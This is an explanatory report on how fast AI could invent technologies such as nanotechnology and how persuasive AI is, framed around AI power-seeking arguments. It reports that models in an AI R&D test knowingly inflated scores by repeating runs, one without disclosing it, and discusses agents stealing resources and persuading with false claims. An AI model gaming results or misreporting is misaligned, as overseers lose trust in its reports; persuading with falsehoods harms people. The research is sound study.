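AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from about 170,000 structures that biologists had measured over half a century. Its success shows that a complicated problem isn't necessarily unsolvable, but AlphaFold relied on a large stock of old experiments. No such stock exists for the reactions that would assemble a nanomachine.

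Another commenter pointed out that errors compound in an untested design. If a machine depends on 1,000 untested steps and each has a 99% chance of being right, the machine has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of working the first time. If each step has a 99.99% chance, the machine's chance rises to about 90%. One of Yudkowsky's defenders argued that a superintelligence would make far fewer mistakes than people do, check its reasoning against data it already had, and add safety margins as bridge builders do. This reply is right about mistakes in reasoning, but it doesn't cover mistakes in the data, because an AI that reasons perfectly from a wrong bond strength will still design the wrong machine.

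The same defender quoted the engineer Eric Drexler, who wrote in his book *Radical Abundance* that nobody calculates the strength of a particular grade of steel. Engineers look it up, or clamp a sample in a machine and pull until it breaks. Once somebody has done this, others can design bridges without repeating the test. An AI could use those measurements to design with steel, but it would have to get somebody to test a new kind of material.

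In a related debate, one participant imagined 10,000 brilliant, immortal people who think for a billion years with limited computing power and effectively no useful experiments. He guessed that they had a 40% chance of inventing molecular nanotechnology. The founder of a nanotechnology company answered that they could spend the billion years trying to work out how many fingers he was holding up behind his back and would still have to guess. The comparison is too harsh, because people can learn a good deal about chemistry from existing measurements but nothing about his fingers. But it shows that the two disagree about whether existing data already contain the missing facts.

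### The plan to build with diamond

Molecular nanotechnology is a good test case because people worked on it with theory and computers for decades before they had much success in the laboratory. Drexler sketched the idea in a 1981 paper and developed it in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. In the Foresight Institute's summary, machines working in a vacuum would hold reactive molecular fragments and add them to exact places on a workpiece. Simple machines would help build better ones, and eventually a desktop "nanofactory" that could cheaply make products such as a laptop with a billion processors.

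Critics sometimes thought Drexler meant a device that could build anything at all. He denied this in notes from a conversation with Open Philanthropy (2015), a grant-making organisation. Open Philanthropy's own brief investigation of the technology found "little consensus about its feasibility".

The chemist Richard Smalley thought the basic operation was impossible. *Mechanosynthesis*, a Biostasis article for people interested in cryonics who hope nanotechnology will one day repair frozen bodies, recounts his dispute with Drexler. Smalley argued that a tool's "fingers" would be too fat to control all the atoms in a reaction at once, and too sticky to reliably release an atom they had bonded to. Drexler answered that his tools would position whole reactive groups, and that their shape and movement would determine which bonds formed and which broke.

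Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle began trying to build a nanofactory in 2000. With others, they formed the Nanofactory Collaboration, which had 25 participants in four countries by 2010. The Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* explains that they chose diamond and similar materials for their strength and stiffness. They needed a way to add carbon atoms to diamond by mechanical force, a process they called diamond mechanosynthesis. They would then have to assemble the resulting parts into machines, run millions of tiny assembly lines side by side, and write software to design it all. They hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

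One of the group's tools is a small cage of carbon atoms with two germanium atoms at its tip, which hold a pair of carbon atoms. The tool presses the pair against a diamond surface, where it bonds, and then pulls away. But the pair is now attached to both the tool and the diamond, and the group calculated that it would tend to come away with the tool rather than stay on the diamond. When they simulated the movement, the germanium tool failed to release the pair four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. They also found that two tools would fuse if their tips met.

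A later paper by the project reported a more advanced simulation in which the germanium tool released the pair every time. Two simulations of the same tool had produced opposite results, and only a laboratory experiment could show which was right. By September 2007, the group had nevertheless calculated 65 sequences of reactions using nine different tools, enough in theory to build diamond, graphene and the tools themselves.

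The experiments began in October 2008 with $3 million in funding, under the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. His team dropped diamond after ten months, having obtained only a few blurred images of the surface. The calculations hadn't covered the cause, which was the difficulty of repairing the microscope's tip. This kind of microscope scans a surface with a very sharp tip that often gets damaged. On silicon, researchers can repair the tip by pressing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so they had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back each time. Without clear images, nobody could have told whether a carbon pair had landed. The team switched to silicon and managed to flip atoms back and forth, but they didn't build anything with carbon.

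A computational physicist who reviewed this record in 2023 concluded that research on diamond mechanosynthesis had more or less stopped. He estimated that at the current pace nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible. He thought AI might speed up the calculations and some of the microscope work, but people would still have to order parts, prepare samples and work out why earlier attempts had failed.

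One reader objected that the pace of human research was irrelevant. He guessed that a million superintelligences would have about an even chance of building some powerful kind of nanofactory within a few years, but only a 5% chance of building one from diamond. The reviewer also put the chance for diamond below 10%, and he was over 95% confident that self-copying machines more impressive than bacteria could be made from some material. They differed mainly over speed. The reviewer thought the AI would have to use human staff working at human speed or spend years getting an automated laboratory built. The reader thought an AI with a whole country's help could have such a laboratory in a year or two, perhaps less. But an AI with that much help would already have a great deal of power.

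In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. His later claim was about what a superintelligence could do, so slow human progress doesn't refute it, though it is a reason to distrust his sense of how hard the problem is. Replying to criticism of the scenario, he said he now mostly talked about "covalently bonded" bacteria, because mentioning diamond made people worry that nobody knew how to assemble it. Covalent bonds are strong links in which atoms share electrons. He argues that much weaker forces hold cell membranes together, so tiny machines with strong bonds throughout could tear cells apart.

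The reviewer answered that every protein already has a covalently bonded backbone, and that enzymes work because they are flexible. A machine that has to pick things up and put them down needs some weak bonds. Yudkowsky may be right that machines stronger than bacteria are possible, but abandoning diamond also means abandoning the only design anyone had worked out in much detail.

### What happened on silicon

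Work in the field has since resumed. CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose papers include Freitas and Merkle as co-authors, has reported a series of experiments on silicon. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., 2025) describes how the company solved the problem of the unreliable tip by inverting the microscope's usual arrangement. It replaced the sharp metal tip, whose last few atoms are uncertain, with specially designed molecules that stand upright on a silicon surface. A flat silicon chip moves above them, and each molecule both images the chip and reacts with it.

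*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes using this method to place carbon. The molecule that supplies the carbon has three legs, a cage with a germanium atom at the top, and a pair of carbon atoms under a protective cap of iodine. Hydrogen covers the silicon chip and keeps it from reacting. The researchers first knock two hydrogen atoms off the chip to make a reactive spot, then use a voltage to remove the iodine. Next they turn the voltage off and bring the chip towards the molecule, 0.05 nanometres further on each attempt, until the image shows that something has happened. If this works, the carbon pair stays attached to the chip when the chip moves away. The whole process takes place in a vacuum at 4 kelvin (−269 °C).

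They placed nine pairs of carbon atoms in an X, and added a second pair on top of some others to make four-atom chains. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same molecule on bare silicon and got much less predictable results. They then designed a new molecule for removing silicon atoms.

| Operation | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom (Barrera and colleagues) | 27 of 28 | 96% |
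| Place a carbon pair on a prepared spot (Cowie and colleagues) | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Lengthen one pair to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Lengthen the other pair to four atoms | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon (Blue and colleagues) | 107 of 197 | 54% |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned molecule | 163 of 163 | 100% |

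These results count against Smalley because, in these cases at least, a tool can carry carbon to a chosen spot and release it. Biostasis reasonably treats this as support for Drexler, while noting that the longest continuous chain had four atoms and that each tool changes when it reacts. The researchers haven't shown that they can reload a tool, and they haven't built anything that moves.

The experiments also allow a rare comparison of calculation with reality. For the carbon pair to stay on the chip, its bond to the germanium has to break before its bond to the silicon. Calculations put the strengths of the two bonds within about 1% of each other, with the silicon bond slightly weaker, which if anything suggested that the carbon would stay on the tool. In Cowie and colleagues' experiments, the germanium bond was nearly always the one that broke. Their fuller simulation of the whole movement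 correctly ended with the carbon on the chip, but it took hundreds of trials to show how often the step worked.

Calculation did better in designing the new molecule. Blue and colleagues replaced the germanium atom with carbon because the calculated bond was stronger, and so more likely to hold while the tool pulled a silicon atom away. They also shortened the legs. The redesigned molecule then removed a silicon atom in all 163 trials, including 100 at the less extreme temperature of 77 kelvin. A good thinker might find such changes much faster than people do, though it would still want to run the trials.

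Errors compound when building a machine this way. The four carbon steps in the table have about a 70% chance of all succeeding, and they place only eight atoms. A sequence of 100 steps at 93% each would succeed about once in 1,400 attempts. But the researchers can look at the surface after every step, and Blue and colleagues spotted a stray silicon atom and removed it. With checks and repairs, a 93% success rate could be enough for larger structures, though every check takes time and so makes the experiment bottleneck worse.

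The 2023 estimate of 60 years now looks less secure because the pace it was based on has changed. But nobody has yet reported building with carbon on diamond in this way, and an 18-atom pattern on silicon came about 18 years after the Nottingham experiments began. Much of the advance came from a new instrument, which fits both Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that researchers can work on their bottlenecks and their critics' argument that such work takes years. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules, so AI may now help with the handling.

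In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler writes that atomically precise structures don't require placing atoms one at a time, and points to recent AI tools for designing biological molecules. If he is right, the record of diamond mechanosynthesis is weaker evidence of how hard nanotechnology would be for an AI, which might use proteins instead.

### Estimating how hard a technology is

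All of these people are guessing how much work nanotechnology would take. In July 2026, Epoch AI proposed a more careful way to make such estimates. Researchers would pick one technology, define it exactly, and state their assumptions about AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think, and what machinery they control. They would then estimate how long those workers would take, or what resources they would need.

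A very rough estimate for mechanosynthesis shows why the assumptions matter. If placing and checking one pair of carbon atoms takes ten minutes, one microscope would need about 19,000 years to build a machine of two billion atoms. A million microscopes working in parallel could finish in a week if the parts could be joined, but somebody would first have to build a million microscopes that work in a vacuum near absolute zero. On these assumptions, thinking faster makes almost no difference unless it leads to a better method or a quicker way of making microscopes.

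Epoch AI knows of only one public example of the kind of study it wants. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could build, and found that its capacity could double in a matter of weeks. In related work, economists study how AI would affect growth, but a growth rate can't be used to predict when a particular weapon will become possible. Engineers have published detailed plans for technologies such as nanotechnology and brain emulation, but they usually don't consider how much sooner large numbers of AIs could carry them out.

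Epoch AI cites two successes in response to people who avoid such work because they think the future is too uncertain. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described a worldwide system of communications satellites about 19 years in advance. Epoch AI admits that it picked successes. The Nanofactory Collaboration would so far count as a failure, because its timetable was badly wrong even though its calculations were careful. Tsiolkovsky's task was much easier, since he showed only that something was possible and gave no date.

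Others object that nobody can model a superintelligence, since it might think of something no human would. Epoch AI suggests first considering what a billion AIs could do if each were as good as the best human experts. If they could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion much cleverer AIs surely could too. If they couldn't, anyone who still expected a superintelligence to build it would have to say which further abilities would make the difference.

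## What AI systems have invented so far

By December 2026, AI systems had proved theorems, designed molecules that worked in the laboratory, and sped up the development of other AI systems. They have done best where answers are quick to check. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of solving a problem each time it tries. If a computer can check an answer in a minute, 500 attempts take about eight hours and have a 99% chance of including a success. If each check takes a week in a laboratory, the same 500 attempts take almost ten years. An AI could therefore seem much more capable in one field than in another, even if its ideas were equally good in both.

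### Theorems and algorithms

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results in fields ranging from high-dimensional geometry to lattice cryptography. An internal version of Astra, then the company's next major model, found the arguments. People used the same model to turn them into papers, and the model then translated each argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. OpenAI estimated that a customer would pay roughly $2,000 in total for the model usage needed to find the solutions.

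According to OpenAI, no one had made progress on the main result of any of the ten problems for at least a decade. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. Without that number, readers can't tell whether it solved ten problems out of twelve or ten out of ten thousand.

In October, OpenAI posted 722 math papers by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. So the model produced something worth posting on roughly 9% of the problems, and some of that was partial progress. Most problems got only one prompt, so more prompting might have produced better results.

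OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). That is 0.4%, but nobody could have read the other 719 carefully in a day. About 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof. People have to check the proofs in the remaining 400 or so themselves. Even computer-checked proofs need a little human work, because someone has to confirm that the statement in the code is the one mathematicians meant.

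The best-known algorithm of the autumn came from a smaller project. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree connects every point in a network using the smallest total length of links, such as the least cable that would join a group of towns. An algorithm runs in linear time if doubling the size of the network at most about doubles the work. Since 1995, researchers had known a linear-time algorithm that relies on random choices, but they had spent decades looking for one that doesn't.

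Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra). They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. Other papers give AI a smaller role. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which cites the spanning tree paper and tackles the related problem of finding shortest routes, credits two versions of Astra with helping to develop some proofs and with drafting. "AI-assisted" can describe either role, and readers have to rely on the authors to say which.

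Solving a famous open problem isn't necessarily useful. The best earlier algorithm without random choices, which Bernard Chazelle published in 2000, takes time proportional to *m* × α(*m*, *n*) for a network with *m* links and *n* points. The function α grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network anyone could build. The new algorithm is therefore a major theoretical result, but it would make little practical difference to a telephone company. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that AI had already made significant contributions to research mathematics on its own by July 2026, but that mathematical results vary in significance. Epoch AI relies on mathematicians' opinions to judge how significant a result is.

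People had also stated all these problems exactly before any AI worked on them, so it was clear what would count as success. Inventors often have to start without such a clear goal. Someone who wants a better way to store electricity has to decide whether to work on batteries, dams or hydrogen, and no one can give them a program that checks the answer.

### Molecules, mixtures and instruments

AI can reduce the number of physical tests needed to find a protein that works. In June 2025 the company Chai Discovery reported on Chai-2, a model that designs antibodies, the proteins the immune system uses to recognise things. The researchers picked 52 target proteins and made at most 20 antibodies designed to stick to each. For half of the targets, at least one design stuck. About 16% of all the designs worked, which the company said was more than 100 times the rate of earlier computer methods.

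If every design had the same independent 16% chance, at least one of 20 attempts would have succeeded for 97% of targets, rather than the observed 50%. The successes must have been concentrated on certain targets, and more designs of the same kind might not have helped much with the others. People also chose the targets, made the antibodies and measured the binding. An antibody that binds to its target in a dish still needs much more work before it could become a medicine.

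A drug called rentosertib has gone further and been tested in patients. Insilico Medicine, a drug company, used AI to pick a protein involved in scarring of the lungs and to design a molecule that blocks that protein. The company had a candidate after about 18 months, having made fewer than 80 molecules, far fewer than chemists usually make. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, doctors at hospitals in China gave 71 patients one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air that patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres on the placebo.

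That is promising, but each group had only about 18 patients, and the margins of error for those two averages overlap. The trial's main purpose was to check safety. By then, tests on people had taken about twice as long as finding the molecule, and larger trials were still to come. AI shortened the part of the work it could do, so the experiment bottleneck accounted for most of the remaining time.

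Those two systems were specialists. In February 2026, OpenAI described connecting GPT-5, a general language model, to a robotic laboratory owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The goal was to lower the cost of making proteins without living cells, which is done by mixing the necessary chemical machinery in small wells. GPT-5 chose the mixtures, the robots made and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to choose the next batch. Over six rounds, they tried more than 36,000 mixtures, and the cost of materials fell from $698 to $422 per gram of protein.

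This is quite close to the loop Yudkowsky imagined, in which an AI plans experiments, learns from the failures and tries again. But people had built the laboratory, set the goal and decided how to measure success, and Ginkgo's staff still handled the chemicals and improved the procedures. The result also covers only one fluorescent protein, which is easy to measure because it glows. Testing 36,000 mixtures is feasible when each is a drop of liquid, but it wouldn't be feasible to build and test that many jet engines.

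Robots can also make checking harder. In 2023 the builders of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported that it had made 41 new materials out of 58 attempted in 17 days. The robots mixed and baked powders and took X-ray measurements, which software used to identify the products. A group of chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reviewed the X-ray data and concluded that none of the materials was new. They found that the software had misread some of the patterns and that many of the products were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions at random. If the critics are right, the laboratory could make materials faster than it could correctly identify them.

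Physicists have also used AI to design experiments. Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari reported in *Physical Review X* in 2025 that a search program had found 50 designs for gravitational-wave detectors that should outperform the best human ones. Nobody has built any of them yet, and a real detector costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Krenn's group had also used another program to look for ways of linking the quantum states of particles of light, and it proposed an arrangement simpler than the standard one. Physicists in Nanjing built this cheaper experiment and reported in December 2024 that it worked.

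### Can AI invent better AI?

New ways of training AI are harder to test than theorems but easier to test than drugs. A computer can score the result, but each test requires training a model, which takes hours and costs money. AI's ability to do this work matters more than most of the other examples because the AI Bostrom describes gets its other skills by improving itself.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that Epoch AI ran in October. Epoch AI gave two models a strong existing training method and asked each to invent a better one. It compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors and no internet access.

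On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. Its method slowed training, so for the same running time it achieved only 15%. The idea also seems to have come from existing methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, which is effectively no improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs, and their notes show that they knew this would inflate the scores. Scores vary by chance from one run to the next, so the best of several runs usually overstates how well the method works. For example, if a useless method's scores typically vary by one point either way, the best of ten runs will be about one and a half points too high on average. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol did not mention them.

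Besides lacking ideas, the models had trouble carrying out a known one. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper during training. Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score, but still didn't match the original. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents a less precise task. They took the research questions of two unpublished papers and had an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on each for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers marked the agents' papers as they would for a leading conference, and gave them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

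The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised most of the people Kirgis and colleagues had asked for predictions. The agents' first ideas resembled those of the human researchers, but the agents tested ambitious ideas with only a few small experiments, dropped them when the experiments failed, and settled for less interesting ones. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but chose its approach after five. When AI reviewers found serious faults, the agents mostly added caveats to their papers instead of starting again.

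The markers knew that AI had written the papers and had their own views on how to answer the questions, so they may have been harsh. Two questions are also a very small sample. But a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the two questions. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports another poor result from November, when five models given 12 hours and powerful chips fell short of the target on 25 machine learning research tasks.

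AI does better when someone gives it a score to improve and lets it make many small changes. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an agent that spent about two days adjusting the code that trains a small language model. It tried around 700 changes and kept about 20, which together made training about 11% faster. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said he hadn't found these improvements himself. AI can also take on larger engineering jobs. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol carried out later stages of training for one of OpenAI's own products. Kirgis and colleagues write that OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks.

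### The speed-up at Anthropic

METR's findings at Anthropic are surprising after these disappointing tests. METR staff worked with the company for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, and studied its internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that the company seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

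The public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gives 1.4. METR thought AI's help accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, progress without that help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate.

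Outsiders can't check all of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR's team hadn't predicted substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A real speed-up seems likely, though its size is uncertain.

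METR reported that AI couldn't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that it soon might. This agrees with the results of the tests by Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues, which examined whether AI could replace a researcher for a whole project. METR instead measured how fast a company full of researchers progresses with AI's help.

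Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, estimated how much help that would take. AI improves through more computing and through better methods, and researchers mainly affect the methods. Suppose each used to add one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four, while computing still adds one, methods have to add three. But finding methods takes experiments as well as researchers' work. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

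rate of finding methods ∝ √(research work × computing for experiments)

If research work and experiments matter equally, and the computing available for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling the rate of progress requires 3² = 9 times as much research work. Cotra's range for this step was four to nine times. Because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, she guessed that AI must now be multiplying researchers' work by about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at around twelve. Both numbers are rough, and hers depends heavily on the assumption of equal importance.

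By the same formula as for the experiment bottleneck, AI could make people ten times faster by doing 90% of their work almost instantly, even if it could do none of the rest. The remaining 10% might consist of choosing a good question, noticing that an approach is hopeless, and deciding what to try next, all of which Kirgis and colleagues' agents did badly. Anthropic's staff can do that part themselves, but an agent working alone fails without it.

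Small improvements can also add up to a large speed-up without any single invention as good as SDPO. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* cites a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and early 2026, 77 records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4, a 32-fold speed-up, although the average record improved the speed by less than 5%. People set most of these records, and AI systems were credited with helping on only four recent ones. But agents now do this kind of searching well, and Anthropic can run far more agents than an outside tester can.

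Two other differences probably matter. METR's data included unreleased models stronger than the ones in the tests, and Mowshowitz reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR also measured progress on tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest for AI to practise on. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it's unclear how well the finding applies to messier work. AI could be improving twice as fast at exams while improving much more slowly at choosing research questions.

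This explanation is less reassuring than the test results alone. If AI already does most of the work and people do the last tenth, learning to do that tenth would remove the agents' main limit at once. Progress might then speed up abruptly, at least until the experiments became the limit.

### Inventing because a goal requires it

For every invention described so far, people chose the problem, whether a theorem, a disease or a training method, and the AI looked for an answer. The argument about AI gaining power requires an agent to invent something without being asked, because the invention would help it reach its goal. For instance, an agent told to raise money for a charity might design a cheaper computer chip so it could afford to run more copies of itself. None of the results above is an example of this, and there seems to be no well-documented public case of an agent developing a new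 technology for a goal that nobody gave it.

Agents improvise on a smaller scale. When rented computers kept crashing during one of Kirgis and colleagues' experiments, the agent traced the problem to a missing folder and fixed it, because its experiments depended on those computers. The OpenAI agents that turned an old wiki into a message board also found their own way to reach a goal. In both cases, though, the agents used existing tools for tasks that people had set.

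Kirgis and colleagues' agents also left more than half of their model budget unspent, even though they knew how much remained, were encouraged to spend it, and rated their own papers as not good enough. This is surprising because Bostrom and Omohundro would expect a capable agent to treat more computing as useful for almost any goal. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the underspending to a poor grasp of time and resources. A more capable agent might not share that weakness, so the unspent money is weak evidence about how such an agent would behave.

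When the models in Epoch AI's test couldn't invent a better training method, they repeated their runs until chance produced a better score, which was much easier. An agent that needs money or computing power may likewise find it far easier to buy, borrow or steal what it needs than to invent something new.

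## How well AI persuades people in experiments

An agent could also ask people for what it needs. Its success would depend partly on how persuasive it is, and researchers have measured AI's persuasiveness in experiments with more than 100,000 participants.

Most of these experiments share a design. Participants rate a political statement from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), chat by text for about ten minutes with a partner who argues for one side, and rate the statement again. Researchers choose at random who meets a persuader and who joins a control group, whose members chat about something neutral. The persuasive effect is

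average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

with an adjustment for where people started. Suppose both groups start at an average of 48, and the persuaded group finishes at 61 and the control group at 49. The effect is 12 points, not 13, because one point of the change happened without any persuasion. An effect of 12 points doesn't mean that 12% of people changed sides, since everyone may have moved a little or a few people a lot.

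### AI against champion debaters

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used this design to compare AI with people who are unusually good at persuading. The researchers ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

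Three of the experiments measured views on ten questions of British policy. The AIs were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to argue mainly by giving information. AI changed people's views more than any of the human groups did.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
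| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All of the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten issues themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000 as well as a bonus for each conversation. They were still only 3.6 points more persuasive than ordinary people, and the AI was 4.6 points more persuasive than the debaters.

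The researchers also looked for individuals who could match the AI. The most persuasive person was a coached debater with an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Each person had at most a couple of dozen conversations, so the researchers adjusted individual estimates towards the group's average. Without that adjustment, a few people appeared to beat the AI, but fewer than would be expected by chance alone.

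These experiments may underestimate how persuasive some of the human groups are. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, yet they did no better than the tournament's top performers. Typing to a stranger probably uses few of the skills canvassers learn from talking to people at their doors. Hackenburg and colleagues also acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators, politicians, or someone the listener already knows and trusts might do better.

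### Coaching the people and slowing the AI

The debaters who came back for a second experiment got a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could read the AI's instructions and practise against it. They could also review their earlier conversations, see how much each had persuaded the other person, and ask what the AI would have said at any point. After two four-hour sessions, their messages were 19% longer and contained 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could have been due to chance.

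Limiting the AI's speed and message length worked much better. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. The researchers therefore made one version of the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write about as much as a debater would. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

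The coached debaters tied with the AI when it had to work at their pace. The AI seems to have had no insight into people that the debaters lacked, or at least none that helped in short messages. It led when its pace wasn't limited because it could say more in the same time. The experiment changed speed and length together, so we can't tell which mattered more.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra words worked because they contained more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the slowed version. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness.

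The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. The reported increase implies that the coached debaters made between four and five claims per conversation. The slowed AI made more than twice as many in messages of about the same length, but was no more persuasive. The debaters must have persuaded people more with each claim, or made up for having fewer claims in some other way.

The chat rules also limited the human persuaders. They couldn't paste in prepared text, which kept them from using AI-written answers, and they couldn't start typing until the other person had replied. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers would be faster. Since speed and length account for the AI's lead, these rules probably made the lead larger than it would be in an ordinary text exchange.

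Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine, although instant 300-word replies strongly suggested a machine. False claims persuaded them about as well as true ones, and their sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

### What makes a model more persuasive

In an earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues to find out what makes AI persuasive. A conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, which suggests that answering people's objections matters.

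Bigger models were slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing used for training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points, so a hundredfold increase would add about 3.2. Two versions of GPT-4o, believed to be the same size, differed by about as much (8.6 points against 11.8) because OpenAI had trained them differently in the later stages.

The researchers then tried to train models for persuasion. Giving a model 9,000 successful conversations to imitate made no measurable difference. They had more success with a second model, which they trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the AI wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the best prediction. This added 2.3 points for models with freely available weights. It raised a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9,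 roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o. Models that companies had already trained heavily gained only about 0.6 points.

An agent could in principle use this method during a task, but the method needed tens of thousands of conversations, each followed by a question about what the person now believed. An agent trying to persuade one administrator would not have such data unless it had already talked to many similar people.

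The models were also more persuasive when told to concentrate on facts and evidence, with an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that psychologists recommend, such as appealing to the listener's own moral values, did worse than simply telling the models to be as persuasive as possible.

Personal information about the listener added only about 0.4 points, and no method of using it added more than one point. This is surprising given the common fear that AI will work out each person's weak spots. However, the models mostly had people's starting opinions, their reasons and some demographic facts, which is far less than a chatbot could draw on after a user had confided in it for a year. Matz and colleagues (2024) found a clear benefit from matching messages to people's personalities, so it remains unclear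 how much personalization helps.

The researchers checked 466,769 claims and found that the training and instructions that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. One likely reason is that a model that has to produce 25 facts in ten minutes runs out of good ones. But a persuasive AI isn't necessarily inaccurate. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, though others were much less accurate.

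### Campaign advertisements, elections and older models

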